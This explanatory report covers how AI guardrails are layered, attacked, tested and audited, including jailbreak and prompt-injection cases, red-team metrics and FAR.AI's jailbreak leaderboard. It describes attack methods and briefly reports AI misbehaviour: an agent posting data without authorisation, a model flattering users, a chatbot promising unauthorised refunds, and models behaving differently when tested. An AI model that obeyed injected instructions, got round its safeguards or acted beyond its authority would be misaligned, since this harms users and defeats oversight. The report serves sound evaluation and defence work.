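# Who audits an AI guardrail, and who is responsible when an attack defeats it

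## What is an AI guardrail, and what counts as defeating it?

An AI guardrail, which many developers call a safeguard, is any measure meant to stop a deployed AI system from producing harmful output or taking harmful action. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and agents that browse the web or write software for a user, run on large language models, which are programs that have learned from large amounts of text how to answer questions and carry out tasks. That text includes virology, chemistry and computer hacking, so a model can acquire knowledge that its developer does not want to give everyone. Guardrails are meant to block access to the dangerous knowledge while keeping the useful knowledge available.

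People attack guardrails out of curiosity, for research or to commit crimes, and some succeed. The questions are then whether anyone competent had checked the guardrail beforehand and who should bear the loss. Both are difficult to answer because a guardrail usually consists of several mechanisms, which different organisations may run.

### The layers a request passes through

A subscriber might ask Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, to turn a known software flaw into a working attack program. The subscriber could be a criminal or a security engineer hired to test a bank's defences. Anthropic describes four layers in the model's cybersecurity guardrails: access controls, safety training, classifiers and offline monitoring.

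Access controls come first, determining who may use which model and under what restrictions. Claude Mythos 5 is built on the same underlying model as Fable 5 but has fewer guardrails. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), only a small number of trusted partners in defensive cybersecurity received Mythos 5 at launch, so the subscriber never reaches the less restricted version. OpenAI also varies restrictions within a single model. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), the model refuses a broader range of requests from accounts that the company assesses as higher risk.

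If a request reaches the model, the model may decline it. Developers train it to do this partly through human ratings of its answers and partly through adversarial training, in which they attack the model and train it to handle those attacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls adversarial training effective but imperfect, because developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it. On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreak evaluations, its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol model refused 59% of requests and its Astra model refused 91.5%, which still left about one in twelve for other layers to catch.

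The next layer consists of classifiers, smaller AI models that check requests or answers and block those they classify as harmful. The simplest arrangement has one check for requests and another for answers. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* describes a monitor that checks the user's text and images before the image generator draws anything, then checks the finished picture before the user sees it. Separate checks are weak against an attacker who makes the request and the answer each look harmless on their own. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a design that addresses this. A detector that needs very little compute monitors the model's internal activity during every conversation and passes suspicious conversations to a stronger classifier, which reads the request and answer together.

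Anthropic classes writing attack programs as "high-risk dual use", work that is useful to both attackers and defenders. For now, Fable 5's classifiers aim to block everything in that category, no matter who asks, because the company lacks good enough controls to limit access to known legitimate users. When they block a request, the subscriber sees a notice and an older, less capable model handles the request instead.

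In offline monitoring, the developer reviews past usage for patterns of abuse and can close accounts. This cannot take back an answer that a user already has, but it may prevent further harmful answers.

In this example Anthropic owns every layer, but often the layers belong to different companies. A guardrail supplier may provide the classifier. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten publicly available guardrail models from Meta, Google, IBM, NVIDIA, Alibaba and the Allen Institute for AI. The deployer, such as a bank that builds a customer assistant on a model it bought, can add its own filters, restrict what the assistant can access and require a human to approve certain actions. Burt, Maietta and Posniewski, in *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*, explain that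 adding filters is appealing because nobody has to retrain the model and one set of filters can serve many uses. A harmful answer may therefore have passed through systems from three companies. Bengio and colleagues note that such companies share limited information with one another, which makes it hard to tell which risks matter most.

### Two errors and the safety margin

A classifier can miss a harmful request (a false negative) or block a harmless one (a false positive). For any given classifier, reducing one type of error tends to increase the other. Anthropic's first generation of these classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks (ways of prompting a model that get past its guardrails) from 86% to 4.4%, but the model refused 0.38% more harmless questions and needed 23.7% more computing. The later two-stage design needed roughly 1% more computing and wrongly refused 0.05% of harmless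 queries during a month of real traffic. At that rate, a service with ten million harmless queries a day would wrongly refuse 5,000 of them.

Anthropic deliberately accepts some of these mistakes. It sets its classifiers to block a band of requests that are probably benign, which it calls the safety margin, so a request has to look very clearly safe to pass. A wide margin catches more disguised harmful requests but annoys more honest users. For Fable 5, the company made the cybersecurity margin much larger than at any earlier launch. It went further in biology, blocking almost all queries at launch, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). In August 2026 a retrained classifier reduced the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%, though professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design remained off limits. Better classifiers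 can therefore ease the trade-off. It is less clear how much more harmful content the new classifier lets through, because Anthropic gave a figure for false positives but said only that the classifier would "generally trigger" on harmful content.

The margin also complicates what counts as defeating a guardrail. Anthropic classifies jailbreaks by what they let through. A minor jailbreak gets past the classifier but only into the safety margin, where the answers are unlikely to hurt anyone. Anthropic put the bypass that led to Fable 5's suspension in June 2026 in this class. A narrow harmful jailbreak yields one specific dangerous behaviour. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests, and developers fear it most because an attacker who needs help with many steps of a plan can reuse it at each one. All three bypass the guardrail, but a developer that counted them equally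 would have a reason to shrink its margin, because a classifier that blocks fewer harmless requests leaves fewer minor jailbreaks to find.

### Four kinds of failure

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. Users have bypassed guardrails by rewording a request, disguising it, or splitting it into steps that each look harmless. Because the user intends the attack, the remaining question about the developer is whether its guardrail was good enough to resist a deliberate attempt.

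In a prompt injection, a third party rather than the user attacks the AI system, by hiding instructions in material that the system reads on the user's behalf, such as a web page, an email or a shared document. The system then follows those instructions. The user has done nothing wrong and may be the victim. *Owner-Harm* (Zhang and Jiang, 2026) collects cases in which the organisation deploying the system was harmed. In two of these cases, security researchers showed in 2024 that hidden instructions could make Slack's AI assistant leak private credentials, and that malicious calendar invitations could make Microsoft 365 Copilot forward sensitive emails to outsiders.

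A guardrail that stops ordinary misuse may do little against injection. Zhang and Jiang ran one layered guardrail on two public test sets. It caught all 176 harmful scenarios in the set about general crime, with no false alarms, but only 4 of 27 injection tasks in the other. Sending an email or a payment looks innocent, and whether it is harmful depends on who receives it and whether the owner wanted it sent. They trace the gap mostly to hand-written rules that did not carry over to unfamiliar tools, since a general-purpose language model used as the judge did about equally well on both sets (62.7% and 59.3%). The exact percentage is uncertain with only 27 tasks, but the result still shows that strength against one attack need not carry over to another. Bengio and colleagues compiled developers' own figures for models released between May 2024 and August 2025, in which the success rates of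 injection attacks fell over time but stayed relatively high.

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can then download the model, run it privately and remove its guardrails without any clever prompting. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that users can easily switch off any filter that sits outside the model and can train the model to stop refusing requests. People have already made thousands of text models with the guardrails disabled this way. The developer can't monitor these copies or recall them. When OpenAI found in April 2025 that an update had made its GPT-4o model flatter users and encourage self-harm, it went back to the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights it has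 published and which people download over three million times a month. Whether a developer should be responsible for what strangers do to a copy depends on how losses should be divided among the parties.

Finally, a system can do harm even when nobody attacks it. In March 2026 an AI agent at Meta posted to an internal forum without authorisation and exposed operational data for two hours. Air Canada's chatbot offered a customer refund terms that the airline had not authorised, and a Canadian tribunal decided the dispute in 2024. Burt and colleagues add plausible but wrong medical advice and unintended discrimination, which may contain no words that a filter would catch. They work for a vendor, Luminos.AI, and have an interest in concluding that filters are not enough, but their examples are fair.

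A guardrail may also be in place but weak, which makes an attack harder to distinguish from ordinary use. The most accurate of the ten guardrail models in Young's study, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, correctly classified 91.0% of prompts from public test sets but only 33.8% of new prompts. A deployer who chose it for its score on the public test sets would have gotten much less protection than expected.

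### Why no guardrail stops every attack

Developers do not promise perfect guardrails, and Anthropic considers it "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks. The UK government's AI Security Institute has reached a similar view from testing leading models, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* records vulnerabilities in every system the institute has tested. Guardrails are hard to perfect because the input is human language. The same request can be phrased in endlessly many ways, and its purpose may be ambiguous even to a careful human. An attacker needs only one phrasing that the defender has failed to handle.

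Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tries to prove this as a theorem in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025). The paper, published in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026, adapts Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every mathematical truth. It treats a guardrail as a "checker" that verifies statements about prompts.

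The proof starts from the claim that a policy forbids infinitely many prompts, since anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by putting harmless text in front of it. It then uses the statement "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than n", where n is a large number. Only finitely many programs have length n or less, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts. If the checker could verify it for even one of them, a simple program could search through all prompts and all proofs until it found such a prompt, and output it. Writing n into the program takes only about log₂ n bits, so for large n the program is far shorter than n. It would therefore output a prompt that only programs longer than n can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify the statement for any of the forbidden prompts it is true of.

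The paper concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, and NIST repeats this in its public summary of June 2026. The proof does not establish that conclusion. The truth that the checker misses concerns the length of computer programs, which a filter does not need to know to block a prompt. The paper also defines its forbidden set as the prompts that the policy blocks, so the theorem would apply even to a guardrail that refused every request and let no attack through. Vassilev acknowledges that the proof gives attackers no method for finding a successful prompt, and that updating a guardrail against newly found prompts still makes their work harder. The proof also does not show how much effort a successful attack would take or how much harm it would do. Vassilev's more practical observation, that a modern model accepts inputs so long that no organisation could test them all,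 is probably the better argument.

*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) gives another impossibility result, but its conditions exclude a guardrail that refuses everything. It covers guardrails that wrap around a model and process its inputs. Such a guardrail cannot eliminate every failure if it preserves the model's usefulness and is continuous, which roughly means that it treats similar prompts similarly. This is closer to the problem that developers face, and it fits the logic of the safety margin, in which more safety means less usefulness. However, a classifier that switches abruptly from "allow" to "block" may not be continuous, so this result is not a proof about every guardrail in use either.

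The case against perfect robustness therefore rests mainly on strong evidence from experience, with some support from theory. But some guardrails are much harder to defeat than others. UK AISI found a fortyfold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimated what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each of four leading models reliably, and the estimates differed more than a hundredfold. NIST similarly advises developers to keep searching for new attacks, keep updating their defenses, limit the damage when an attack succeeds, and aim to make attacks cost more than attackers can afford. On this view, a successful attack alone is weak evidence that a guardrail was poor, and the effort it took and what the attacker gained are better evidence.

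### Test, evaluation and audit

Testing measures that effort. Tests, evaluations and audits are different things, though people often use the words interchangeably. A test is a trial with a recorded result. For example, Anthropic's testers made 198,000 attempts to defeat its two-stage classifier system over more than 1,700 hours, and found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. An evaluation is a judgement based on tests and other evidence, as when OpenAI concluded that Astra's guardrails reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release under its own safety policy. In an audit, a party independent of the developer checks whether a claim is true or a standard is met.

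A test by outsiders is not necessarily an audit. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested Fable 5's guardrails before and after the June 2026 changes, and Anthropic reported that they agreed the guardrails were "extraordinarily strong". The test was independent, but the public learned of the researchers' favourable opinion through Anthropic, with no stated standard that the guardrails had met. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues observed that no standardised external audits existed for the safety policies developers use to decide what guardrails a model needs.

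## What can adversarial testing prove about a guardrail?

Adversarial testing, also called red-teaming, means trying to defeat a guardrail to learn how strong it is. One successful attack proves that a person with the tester's skill, tools and time can get past the guardrail. A failed attack proves less, because the testers may have lacked skill or time, or tried the wrong methods. Anyone relying on a test therefore has to know what the testers measured and how they chose their attacks.

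### Success rates, hours and dollars

The most common measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that get harmful help out of the system. It is easy to compute but also easy to misread, because an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts against a guardrail that fails 1% of the time has a 63% chance of at least one success. The rate also depends on what counts as a success. In Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), testers look for one technique that works on eight harmful queries, and an answer counts if it scores at least half as well as the answer from a model without guardrails. Raising that threshold to 90% would turn some successes into failures with no change in the guardrail.

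The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes an automated search for universal jailbreaks that used over 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time. OpenAI then tested the best jailbreak it had found on CyberGym, a collection of long cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model succeeded 83.0% of the time, against 83.6% for the same model without the jailbreak, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's performance. With the guardrails on, the attack succeeded 10.0% of the time, and after OpenAI added further defences, 0%. The 0% figure covers a single attack that OpenAI had already studied, so it is very weak evidence about attacks that OpenAI has not seen.

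Expert time, the hours skilled testers need to find their first bypass, is a closer measure of the effort an attacker needs. Davies, a researcher at UK AISI, used it throughout the talk *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) but called it "pretty rough". The fortyfold difference the institute found between two models was an increase from about ten minutes for the older model to over seven hours for the newer one. On a single model, testers needed about five hours for requests about biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful requests. Times for the latest models from different companies ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours.

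The ten-minute result shows why expert time is a rough measure. The testers already knew a public attack that worked on that model, so their time reflected what they had read as well as how good the guardrail was. Expert time also measures only how long it takes to discover a jailbreak. Once somebody publishes one that works, the next attacker can copy it in minutes. Davies concludes that robustness has come mainly from companies' investment in guardrails. In a competition that the institute helped to run, more capable models were only slightly harder to jailbreak, so a customer cannot assume that a capable model has a strong guardrail.

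Estimating the dollar cost of finding a universal jailbreak lets analysts compare different kinds of attacks. This measure requires more assumptions than the others, and the same test can yield very different costs depending on how the analyst models the attacker.

### Fixed lists and testers who adapt

The simplest way to compare many systems is to run the same attacks against all of them. *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* presents a benchmark that does this, from MLCommons, which develops shared AI benchmarks with industry and university researchers. Version 0.5 first scores a system's safety on ordinary harmful prompts. It then applies a standard set of jailbreaks, grades the answers with the same automated evaluator and reports the fall in the score as the "Resilience Gap". MLCommons tested 39 text systems and five that also accept images. The average score fell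 by 19.81 percentage points for the text systems and 25.27 points for the others. Under attack, 35 of the 39 text systems received a lower safety grade, and MLCommons found none that scored as well as it had without the attacks.

Using one evaluator for both halves makes the comparison fair, but a smaller gap between the scores doesn't always mean a safer system. A system that drops from 95 to 80 is still safer than one that drops from 50 to 45. Averaging across attack tactics also makes a system look safer than it is, because a real attacker will settle on whichever tactic works best against it. MLCommons found that a tactic that works well on one system may do little to another.

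A more basic weakness of a fixed list is that developers can prepare for it. A guardrail can pass simply because its developer has seen the test prompts. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, the technical report behind FAR.AI's ranking, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) expected exact copies of public jailbreaks to do poorly because companies patch the ones that circulate widely, so they kept the underlying ideas and wrote new versions. The steep fall in accuracy that Young measured on new prompts suggests how large the effect of having seen the prompts can be.

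An adaptive tester sends an attack, looks at what the guardrail blocked, changes the attack and tries again, as a serious attacker would. UK AISI tested GPT-5.5 this way in spring 2026. Its experts found a universal jailbreak that drew prohibited content on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, including when the model worked as an agent over many turns, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The work took six hours, according to another news report, *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*. In the week of 29 June, FAR.AI ran its fixed set of attacks against GPT-5.5 and found no universal jailbreak in any domain. OpenAI's repairs may explain part of the difference, but nobody outside the company can say how much, because a configuration problem prevented UK AISI from checking them.

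Software can now do some of the adapting. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Timm and colleagues left out this technique and others like it. They consider these methods especially effective against strong guardrails, where fixed attacks stop making progress, but too expensive to run across thousands of combinations.

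### What 10,000 failed attempts prove

Suppose testers make 10,000 attempts on a guardrail and all of them fail. If each attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of no successes in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 10,000 attempts, it gives an upper bound of 3 in 10,000 on the attack success rate, at 95% confidence. If the true rate were higher, a run with no successes would happen less than one time in twenty.

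The true rate could be zero, but the test has not ruled out a rate of 3 in 10,000. At that rate, an attacker who also makes 10,000 attempts has a probability of 1 − (1 − 0.0003)^10,000, or about 95%, of succeeding at least once. A test with no successes therefore gives little assurance against an attacker who makes as many attempts as the testers did. To be equally confident that this attacker has at most a 5% chance, the testers would need about 584,000 attempts without a success, 58 times the attacker's number. A developer might be able to run that many with software, but a team of human experts could not.

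Real attempts are not independent, however, because testers often send many versions of one idea, and these tend to succeed or fail together. If the 10,000 attempts consisted of 100 ideas in 100 wordings each, and the wording made no difference, the testers would effectively have made 100 trials. The upper bound would then be about 3% per idea, a hundred times higher than if all the attempts were independent.

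Attackers' attempts are also connected, because attackers learn from each refusal and their chance of success can rise as they go on. Once they have a universal jailbreak, they can reuse it, and almost every later attempt succeeds. But developers learn from the attempts too, and OpenAI can restrict or ban an account that repeatedly triggers its monitors, which makes a long series of attempts harder to complete than the formula assumes. The net effect could raise or lower an attacker's chances. The formula can never cover a type of attack that the testers did not try, because its bound applies only to attempts chosen in the way the testers chose theirs.

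Applying the rule of three to Anthropic's 198,000 attempts without a universal jailbreak would give an upper bound of about 1.5 in 100,000 on the success rate. But the rule assumes independent trials, and a person may send hundreds of messages while building a single jailbreak, so the number of independent trials was probably far smaller. The hours the testers spent are more informative. The rule is least suited to tests that resemble real attacks, and an auditor who quotes a bound from such a test should explain what counted as a trial.

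### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit based in Berkeley, ran a test that fits the formula better. It collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks from research papers, code repositories, online forums and its own work, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The team drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose another 500. The team then tried all 1,500 on four leading models with harmful requests in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

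Each domain had 72 requests. Half openly stated a harmful purpose, and half were technical requests that outside experts had reviewed to check that they were dangerous regardless of the stated motive. Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so the team screened the combinations in three stages. A combination had to work on four of eight requests in a domain, then on half of another 24, and finally on at least three quarters of all 72. FAR.AI calls a combination that passes the last stage a universal jailbreak for that model and domain.

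| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Average cost to find one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found below about $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found below about $14,000 |

Attack combinations chosen by an expert were universal much more often than random ones. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal, compared with 6% of the random ones. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 2%. The expert chose combinations from general experience and did not adjust them to any model's answers, so this was still a fixed list. The same attacks often worked elsewhere, so the zeros in the table are less likely to be the result of a bad test.

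The dollar figures are much less certain than the ranking of the models. The $58 is what FAR.AI spent testing Grok 4.5 with random combinations, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. That average can differ from what an attacker would spend to find just one, particularly if many of the successes are near-copies of each other. Timm and colleagues also modelled an attacker who tests combinations in random order, drops the weak ones early and stops at the first reliable jailbreak. They corrected for near-copies by comparing how many building blocks the successful combinations shared. For Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain, the simple average was $24, the modelled cost was $206, and an attacker who skipped the early screening would pay $954, about forty times the simple average. The order of the models stayed the same under every assumption the team tried.

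The $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol comes from the rule of three. With no successes, the cost formula would divide by zero, so the team replaced the number of successes with three. The result therefore grows with the size of the test. If FAR.AI had tried ten times as many combinations and found nothing, it would have reported about $140,000 for the same guardrails. The formula also gives an average, so a lucky attacker could pay much less. By the same rule, testing 1,000 random combinations without a success doesn't rule out that up to 0.3% of the whole pool are universal jailbreaks, which would be 300,000 in a pool of 100 million.

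According to FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, $58 was enough for an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked "across every domain we tested". The technical report does not support this. In the report, a jailbreak counts if it is universal in at least one domain, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

Even that biology result is uncertain, because it relies on automated graders to decide whether each answer was harmful. When FAR.AI checked the graders against human judgements of 600 answers, they had wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed attacks and missed 23.6% of the successful ones, including a third of those in biology. If those misses were spread evenly, a biology jailbreak that always worked would score about 67% and fail to qualify as universal. The misses can't be spread entirely evenly, since the same method recorded ten universal biology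 jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3, but FAR.AI may still have undercounted. This is less of a worry for the two strongest developers, because human reviewers read 200 answers from GPT-5.5 and an earlier Claude model and found no successful jailbreaks.

### A minimum standard

Alongside the ranking, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Under this standard, no known or easily found example of these fixed attacks should reliably get usable help from a model in the five domains. FAR.AI reasons that other developers could meet it because several already run defences that stop these attacks and have publicly described those defences. It considers a model that fails to be below the state of the art, though passing does not prove that a model is secure.

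This asymmetry is sensible, and it gives auditors a stated standard for at least one part of a guardrail's job. People can still disagree about what counts as "reliable" or "easily found". FAR.AI's own test sets the threshold at three quarters of requests, so a jailbreak that worked on 70% of them would not count, though that success rate would be enough for many criminals.

Timm and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They tested models only in conversation, not as agents with tools. They checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct. Their prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, interviewed for The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, said the test was deliberately not the hardest possible.

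### The jailbreaks that others found in GPT-5.6 Sol

FAR.AI's clean result for GPT-5.6 Sol seems to conflict with OpenAI's own account of the model. UK AISI tested the model's guardrails in several rounds and found universal jailbreaks in the cyber domain in every round, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding software flaws and developing attack programs, and they appeared to leave its abilities intact.

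The order of events removes most of the conflict. OpenAI gave four private testing organisations access from 3 June 2026. On 29 June, *OpenAI Reveals GPT-5.6 Sol Cybersecurity Model, Restricts Early Access* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the company was previewing the model to a small vetted group at the US government's request. When OpenAI published the system card on 9 July, the model was broadly available, UK AISI had already reported its jailbreaks, and OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate them. FAR.AI tested the model in the week of 13 July and published its results on 29 July, so it tested guardrails that OpenAI had just repaired. UK AISI expected more testing to find similar jailbreaks.

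Claude Fable 5 had a similar history. The US government restricted it in June over a cybersecurity jailbreak, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July after addressing the problem, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*. FAR.AI tested it about two weeks later. Both models that withstood FAR.AI's attacks had therefore recently been repaired after someone else's attack succeeded. This is a good argument for adaptive testing before launch, and a reason not to read the leaderboard as a record of the models' past performance.

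The test conditions also differed. OpenAI let UK AISI see its exact policy wording, the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and the classifiers' decisions as they happened. Real attackers have none of this, so the guardrail would probably hold out longer against them than "within hours" suggests. FAR.AI had only ordinary access, but its attacks never adapted, which makes the guardrail look stronger. The difficulty for a skilled outsider probably lies somewhere between the two results, but the tests can't show where.

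### From a test result to a decision

The time experts need to jailbreak a model does not settle whether it is safe enough to release, even if that time is seven hours. UK AISI tried to connect such evidence to the release decision in *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (February 2025), which asks a developer to begin by stating what its guardrails must prevent and which attackers it has in mind. The developer then lists its guardrails, collects evidence that they work, plans regular retesting, and decides whether the evidence and the plan together are sufficient. AISI wants third parties to gather some of the evidence or assess what the developer gathered. For an auditor, the most important step is stating the requirement in advance, because otherwise the developer can choose a requirement to fit the results.

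*Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a May 2025 paper by AISI and several collaborators, describes a hypothetical developer that hires testers to estimate how much effort an attacker needs to evade each guardrail. The developer combines these estimates into an overall delay. It enters that delay into a model of misuse, along with evidence about what the AI system could help an attacker do and assumptions about who might try, to estimate how much harm the guardrails prevent. After release, the developer keeps testing or pays outsiders for jailbreaks, and it strengthens the guardrails or changes the deployment if the estimated risk becomes too high.

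This is the most complete answer so far to how much protection a guardrail gives when experts need a certain number of hours to defeat it. Seven hours of skilled work may be enough to discourage someone acting on impulse, but it will hardly slow a well-funded group. The final estimate is only as good as its assumptions about attackers, which a red team cannot test. Nobody knows how many people would attempt a biological attack with an AI system's help, or how many of them would give up after a week of refusals.

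Tests also have to match the access attackers will have. In October 2026, UK AISI reported on filtering, in which a developer leaves dangerous material out of a model's training data. For biological models with published weights, it found filtering effective and selective, "but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning", meaning that further training might restore what the developer had left out. A test that only put questions to such a model would have missed this weakness, which anyone who downloads the weights can exploit.

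### What an auditor can say after a clean test

An auditor can report what happened in enough detail for someone else to repeat the test. For example, in the week of 13 July 2026, FAR.AI tried 1,500 fixed attack combinations on Claude Fable 5 through its ordinary programming interface, and none worked on as many as three quarters of the harmful requests in any of five domains. The auditor could add that the same attacks produced hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two competing models, and that the graders miss some successful attacks. These results show that Fable 5 resisted these attacks much better than Grok 4.5 did, but not that Fable 5 is secure or that breaking it would cost a criminal $14,000.

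A clean result from adaptive testers supports a stronger claim, provided that the auditor describes the testers. A bank choosing a model could use a statement such as "Five specialists who had broken earlier versions failed in 300 hours." It would learn little from "Our red team found no critical issues," because it could not tell how skilled the team was or how hard it tried. The auditor should also state how much of the guardrail the testers could see and what contract they worked under.

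The statement also needs a version and a date, because a newer model can be better protected in one domain and worse in others. Grok 4.5 had no universal biology jailbreaks, compared with ten for Grok 4.3, but it yielded more universal jailbreaks overall in the random search. Two versions can also share a name. In August 2026 OpenAI released a new GPT-5.6 Sol but kept the July version in its Codex programming tool and ChatGPT Work, according to *GPT-5.6 August Updates*. FAR.AI's July test covers only the older version.

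## Who tests and audits guardrails today, and on what terms?

Developers test their own guardrails, hire outsiders to test them, and give government institutes access to test them. Since the second half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have also brought outside assessors into their offices. Other people find bypasses through bug bounties, which pay for reports of flaws, or without any invitation. The testers with the most access are usually the least free to discuss what they find. A company's own engineers can examine the whole guardrail but need their employer's approval to publish. Uninvited researchers have only a customer's access, though they can publish almost anything.

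| Tester | Who chooses them | Who pays | What they can see | What they can publish | Must anyone act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | Developer | Developer | Everything | What the company approves | Only under company policy |
| Hired outside testers | Developer | Developer, in money or computing | The model, sometimes early versions | Their findings, after the developer reviews the draft | No |
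| Government institutes | Government, with the developer's agreement | Taxpayers | What the developer shares, sometimes a great deal | Varies | No, though the government may step in |
| Embedded assessors | Developer | Some take no fee; the developer supplies computing | Selected models, records and staff | Their findings, with redactions | No published duty |
| Bug-bounty participants | Developer, from applicants | Developer, per accepted report | Usually only the model | Nothing without consent, in the main programmes | No |
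| Uninvited researchers | Themselves | Themselves or their funders | What any customer sees | Whatever they dare to | No |

Few of these testers call themselves auditors. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models and takes part in several of these arrangements, wrote in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had "not intended to claim to have audited anything". According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, so a company can keep that pledge without commissioning an audit.

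### The developer's staff and the testers it hires

A developer's own team has the most access to a guardrail. It can read the classifier's decisions, change the guardrail and attack it again the same day. It can also run tests on a scale that few outsiders could match, as OpenAI did in its 700,000-hour automated search for jailbreaks. But the public learns the results from documents the company writes, and a team that finds a serious flaw shortly before launch has to report it to managers who want to launch.

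Outside testers bring fresh methods and have no reputation invested in the guardrail. OpenAI has supported independent evaluations of early model versions since GPT-4. *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) collects AI companies' answers to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades their safety practices. In it, OpenAI listed the US and UK government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as outside testers. It had given them early versions of its o3 model and the final launch candidates.

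OpenAI pays such testers in money or subsidised computing, and according to a summary of its terms by Stan Ventures, the payment never depends on whether the results are favourable. The testers sign confidentiality agreements that allow them to publish, and OpenAI reviews their drafts to remove proprietary or risky information, not to change their conclusions. These terms are reasonable, though no contract for a single test could remove the testers' wish to be hired again.

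An organisation on a developer's list of testers may not have tested a guardrail. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks through the ordinary programming interface, with a little extra information from the company. METR was testing what the model could do, and could not find an upper limit. OpenAI's examples of outside assessments for GPT-5 also mostly cover abilities and dispositions: working alone for long periods, deceiving its overseers, planning laboratory work, and hacking. A model's results on these tests do not establish how strong its guardrail is.

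FAR.AI, the nonprofit behind the jailbreak leaderboard, tests guardrails before release for many developers. Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety training programme MATS, and Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) that developers listen to FAR.AI but dispute how serious its findings are, set their own timetables for repairs and do not guarantee that they will act. A smaller contractor with fewer contacts is unlikely to get such a guarantee either.

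Timing limits hired testers too. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that, until recently, outsiders often received only the final version of a model shortly before its public release. Apollo, which studies whether AI systems deceive or work against their developers, worries mainly about harm that begins inside the company before release. Late testing is also a problem for ordinary guardrails, because a developer that learns of a flaw days before launch must delay the launch or rush a repair.

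### Government institutes

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute, both government bodies, do much of the outside testing of how well guardrails withstand attack. Taxpayers fund them, so they don't depend on contracts from developers, but they do need developers' cooperation. The UK institute saw the inner workings of GPT-5.6 Sol's guardrails only because OpenAI agreed to show them.

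The institutes differ in how their findings reach the public. The UK institute published its own account of vulnerabilities in the models it has tested, although the details of its GPT-5.6 jailbreaks appeared in OpenAI's system card. Anthropic made public CAISI's favourable opinion of Fable 5's guardrails, so readers can't tell what CAISI would have added or left out.

Neither institute is a regulator or can order a developer to repair a guardrail. Their findings still carry more weight than a nonprofit's because the governments behind them have other powers. The US government restricted Fable 5 in June 2026 over a single reported jailbreak, which gives developers good reason to take CAISI seriously.

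### Assessors inside the company

An embedded assessor is an outsider who works within a developer's offices or systems and can examine internal records as well as the finished model. Apollo gives three reasons for wanting embedded assessors. First, some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. Second, many risks depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether monitors cover every use and what staff do about an alert. Third, a model may behave differently when it detects a test. The second reason applies directly to guardrails, because someone sending prompts from outside cannot tell whether anybody reads the alerts.

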